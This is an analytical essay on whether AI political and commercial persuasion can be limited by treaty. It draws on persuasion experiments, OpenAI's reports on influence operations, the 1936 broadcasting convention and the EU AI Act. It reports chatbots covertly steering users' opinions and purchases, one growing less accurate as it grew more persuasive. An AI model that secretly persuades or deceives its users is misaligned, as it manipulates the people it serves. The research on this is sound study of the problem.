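ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, of the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, accuse NATO of "conceptual stretching". NATO's concept of cognitive warfare includes physical attacks meant to have a psychological effect, and protecting the minds of one's own side. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Girodano (2026) defends a broad view and insists that the subject is more than "PSYOPS with better tools". A broad definition may help a staff officer plan a defence, but it gives a treaty negotiator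 little idea of what to forbid, because it covers a frightening missile strike, a news broadcast and a training course for soldiers.

### What AI persuasion measurably does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 19 AI models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who gave American voters a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election.

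Researchers have since tested AI against skilled people and measured actions as well as opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had readers choose an e-book from a catalogue after secretly marking a fifth of its titles as sponsored.

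All of these participants were paid, and most had little choice about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for a month, and then had it quietly argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

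| Experiment | People | Comparison | Effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (political issues) | 76,977 British adults | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average; an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive design | 36–42% after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (candidates) | 2,306 Americans | Random assignment to a Harris or Trump chatbot | Trump supporters moved 3.9 points towards Harris; Harris supporters moved 2.3 towards Trump | About a third after a month |
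| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (experts) | 6,923 people | A neutral chat, and human persuaders | About 14 points against the neutral chat; 4.6 more than elite debaters | 12.9 points fell to 1.9 after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (petitions) | 14,779 British adults | A neutral chat | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signed, in two studies | — |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2026 (purchases) | 2,012 e-book readers | A search page with sponsored books near the top | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 22.4% | About 5 points fewer kept the book once told of the steering |
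| Velez and colleagues, 2026 (ordinary use) | 3,160 American voters | The same chatbot without the instruction | 1 point after eight covert weeks; 21 points after one open conversation | — |

Lin and colleagues found larger shifts abroad, of about ten points among opposing voters in Canada and Poland.

AI's advantage over people seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can produce. In the contest with experts, models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were true.

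Accuracy often fell. In the 2025 experiment, 81% of claims were rated accurate overall. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. Listeners are a poor safeguard, because in the contest with experts, whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

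Two of these findings count against using compute limits to control persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model small enough for a laptop and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching a much larger commercial model. The petition study also found no correlation between how well a method changed opinions and how well it got people to sign. An inspectorate that tested only how well models change opinions could therefore approve one that was very good at mobilising people who already agreed.

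The experiment in ordinary use is the most reassuring evidence. The chatbot found an opportunity to persuade in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was trying to persuade never encountered its argument. The one-point effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale of attitudes showed a slight shift. Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

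Reach therefore matters at least as much as skill. Roughly:

**average shift = share of people reached × shift in each person reached**

Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a long conversation that moves each by 12.9 points. Average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.26 points if the vote is immediate, or by about 0.04 if it is many months later, when only 1.9 points of each shift remain. Moving the average by one point would require such conversations with about 8% of the electorate just before the vote. Few foreign agencies could do that, but a popular chatbot already has a large enough audience. Fading matters less for purchases, because the seller already has the money when the customer reconsiders.

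### Real influence operations

The operations that AI companies have documented are elaborate but mostly small. OpenAI rates them on a six-category scale, from posts that never leave one platform to campaigns that provoke violence or a change of policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham research institute that listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The operators had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked. Their social media posts drew few views, and their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

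OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a much bigger Chinese effort. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT work on reports about "cyber special operations", which indicated that hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts were involved. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the group had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI also found that views of AI-written posts from a single batch in a Russian-linked operation ranged from almost none to tens of thousands, probably depending on how popular the account was.

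In October 2026 OpenAI described two influence operations that got into legitimate institutions. The Russian one ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI put it in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian one invented seven reporters and placed almost 100 stories under their names in small and medium-sized outlets, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

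This record has obvious gaps. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and some evidence comes from operators who have reason to exaggerate when reporting to their bosses. The ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, likewise accepts that AI can produce more and better campaigns but leaves their effect on public opinion in doubt.

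Foreign operators might also reach people through the chatbots they already use. Shortly before the American midterm elections, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Velez and colleagues' chatbot struggled to start conversations, but people who ask a chatbot about a rumour start the conversation themselves.

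### Applying the arms-control categories

Persuasion can't be capped like a weapon because there is no stockpile to count. Counting models wouldn't solve this, since one model can produce a million messages or none. The number of messages is also a bad measure of danger, because most go unread. A ban on possessing models that can persuade would fail because a chatbot used to recommend books can also be used to recommend political candidates.

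Inspection looks more promising for a company's public chatbot, which anyone can question. An inspector could try to detect either a change in opinion or the messages that cause it. By a standard sample-size calculation, reliably detecting a one-point effect like the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment would take about 37,000 people. Reading the chatbot's replies would take a much smaller sample. If the chatbot raises its subject in 3.4% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 97% chance of containing at least one example. The inspector would still need an unmodified model for comparison and some idea of which subject to look for. This method wouldn't reach a private model inside an intelligence service.

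Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, and finding out can take a long time. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, writes that OpenAI's October report linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. The evidence surfaced because the operators used ChatGPT to write up their work for a superior. A more careful group would have used a model on its own computers.

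The harm also builds gradually, with no clear threshold like a nuclear explosion. No single article makes a country distrust its elections. This makes it hard for a government to decide when to respond, because it will be late if it waits for proof of serious damage and will be responding constantly if it acts on the first fake account.

Free speech is the deepest obstacle to limiting persuasion like a weapon. A Chinese operative posing as an American may make the same argument against a new AI law, in the same words, as a real American. Inspectors would have to investigate who was speaking to tell foreign interference from ordinary politics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, aimed at the American debate over AI. American law also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down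 a rule that the post office could deliver foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it.

Other governments want a treaty because it would restrict content. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations that would have committed countries to curb information that undermines another country's political, economic or social stability. A government could use such a rule against foreign bot networks, but also against a foreign newspaper that reported on corruption. Talks between Washington and Beijing on a "cognitive security" agreement would probably break down over whether to restrict content before they got to AI.

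### Radio as a precedent

Governments have tried to limit persuasion by treaty before. In 1936 the League of Nations sponsored the *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. Each party had to stop broadcasts from its territory that would "incite the population of any territory to acts incompatible with the internal order" or security of that territory. The convention also prohibited incitement to war and statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were false. Governments had to correct such statements, and disputes could go to arbitration.

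The governments that most worried the others did not join. Italy's delegation walked out of the conference and Hungary's declined to sign, according to the Evening Star's *In Cause of Peace* (1936). The Soviet Union signed but declared that it would have no obligations to countries with which it had no diplomatic relations. On 31 March 1938, two days before the convention took effect, Britain's prime minister told Parliament that 28 countries had signed, only six of them had ratified, and two others had joined later. Neither Germany nor Italy had signed, according to Hansard (1938). A year later, Grandin (1939) complained in *The Political Use of the Radio* that broadcasting often served "to incite hatred throughout the world".

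The convention never formally ended. Its terms, reprinted in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1985), say that it lapses only if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. But its membership changed in the 1980s, as governments that ran Western radio stations lost interest in it and governments that objected to those stations found a use for it. France withdrew in April 1984, according to the United Nations, and Britain and the Netherlands also left that decade. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia joined in the same period.

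Radio jamming was hard to limit even though it was easy to detect. From 1948 the Soviet Union broadcast noise on the frequencies of the Voice of America and other Western stations, and anybody with a receiver could hear it. Moscow called this a defence against hostile propaganda, while Western governments called it censorship. The UN General Assembly condemned it in 1950. An attempt in the 1950s to update the 1936 convention, partly by protecting reception of foreign broadcasts, failed. Soviet jamming eased in 1963, resumed when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, eased in 1973, and resumed during the Polish strikes of 1980. It stopped in 1988, when Soviet leaders no longer thought it was worthwhile.

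A promise between two governments was little more effective. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in 1933, Moscow pledged to restrain organisations under its control from agitating in America. Washington protested two years later, after American communists took part in a congress of the Communist International in Moscow. The Soviet government replied that it was not responsible for the International. A pledge on AI influence would need to address the same excuse, since governments often work through contractors and sympathetic volunteers.

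### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies whatever the message, but only if the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act separately bans exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

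Like the chemical convention's general purpose criterion, this prohibition covers techniques that nobody has invented yet, but the harm condition narrows it considerably. When Salvi and colleagues told some chatbots to hide their persuasion, 40.7% of readers still chose a sponsored book, and very few could tell which titles the chatbot had promoted. That looks like deception, but a poorly chosen book isn't significant harm. At the other extreme, OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that used flirtatious chatbots to pass Indonesian men on to swindlers. That would clearly cause significant harm, but fraud is already a crime. The prohibition probably matters most between these cases, for instance if a companion app feigned distress to keep a lonely customer paying.

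The Act is not a substitute for a treaty. It can bind foreign companies whose systems people use in Europe, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover a European intelligence service, and in practice it can't be enforced against a Russian one.

### Measures that could still work

Disclosure is the easiest measure to agree on, but its effect depends on what people learn. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. Telling them that an AI had written the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them, even though nearly all believed the label. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning also had little effect on the e-book readers, 55.5% of whom still chose a promoted title.

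Warnings about motive worked better in politics. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or users can prompt AI to persuade and that it may present evidence selectively. Across 3,208 Americans, the warning cut opinion change by about 48% without significantly reducing general trust in AI. Participants read it just before the conversation, so it may work less well after repeated exposure. The finding still suggests that a disclosure rule should require a political chatbot to state whose case it is arguing, as well as that it is a machine. Covert operators would ignore the rule, but platforms could remove them for breaking it without judging their opinions.

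Governments could also promise to leave certain targets alone. In November 2023 Xi reportedly told Joe Biden that China would not interfere in the 2024 American presidential election. American intelligence officials later judged that China had stayed out of the presidential race but had tried to influence some races for Congress. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise had some effect or China had never planned to get involved. Election pledges also favor the United States, because China has no competitive national elections to protect. Beijing would want something else in return, such as an end to covert American campaigns like the one the US military ran in 2020 and 2021 to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

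A pledge not to deceive the people who control nuclear weapons is more balanced, because a forged video of a president ordering a strike, or false data fed to the software that sorts missile warnings, could start a war that destroys both countries. The pledge would put certain targets off limits without restricting opinions, so it would raise few free-speech questions. Neither government could verify that the other was keeping it, but each could protect itself by authenticating official messages. If a convincing forgery appeared, the US-China incident channel could carry a quick denial.

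Companies and their own governments would probably share most warnings of influence campaigns with each other. AI developers can see planning that platforms and spy agencies miss, and OpenAI says it shared its October findings with the authorities. Warning the rival government is less useful when that government ordered the campaign, but it could help against criminals or a third country impersonating one side.

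Countries can build resilience without an agreement. Besides warnings, it includes independent audits of popular chatbots, reliable news sources and quick correction of forgeries. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law institute, found that chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories but that most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, even their own. Unlike missile defences, resilience does not threaten another country's ability to retaliate. But if a government defines resilience as blocking foreign news, the dispute over jamming returns.

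### Domestic law or a treaty

The evidence on reach favours consumer protection and election law. The companies that run popular chatbots are best placed to influence large numbers of people through AI, and their offices, bank accounts and customers fall under some government's jurisdiction. A court can order a company to hand over the instructions it gives its model, which a foreign inspector is unlikely to see. The test in consumer law is already whether a seller misled people, so no definition of propaganda is needed. Election law can require campaigns to reveal who paid for a chatbot. In 1938, the year the broadcasting convention took effect, Congress responded to Nazi propaganda with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose their work for foreign interests. The United States still enforces that law.

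But these laws do not bind foreign states. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians over a campaign of fake social media accounts during the 2016 election. Russia did not hand them over, and in 2020 the prosecutors dropped the case against one of the companies they had charged. A treaty would have the modest benefit of giving the victim an agreed rule to cite when it imposed sanctions. But the 1936 convention suggests that the states most worth binding might not join.

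Domestic law can still make a foreign campaign harder to run. Governments can require platforms to remove fake accounts, newspapers to verify their contributors' identities, and local employees of a foreign front to register. The Chinese group that could not get help from ChatGPT seems to have gone ahead without it, so refusing access to one model has limited effect. But a state that writes its propaganda on its own computers still has to publish it, usually through a platform, news outlet or chatbot subject to the target country's laws.
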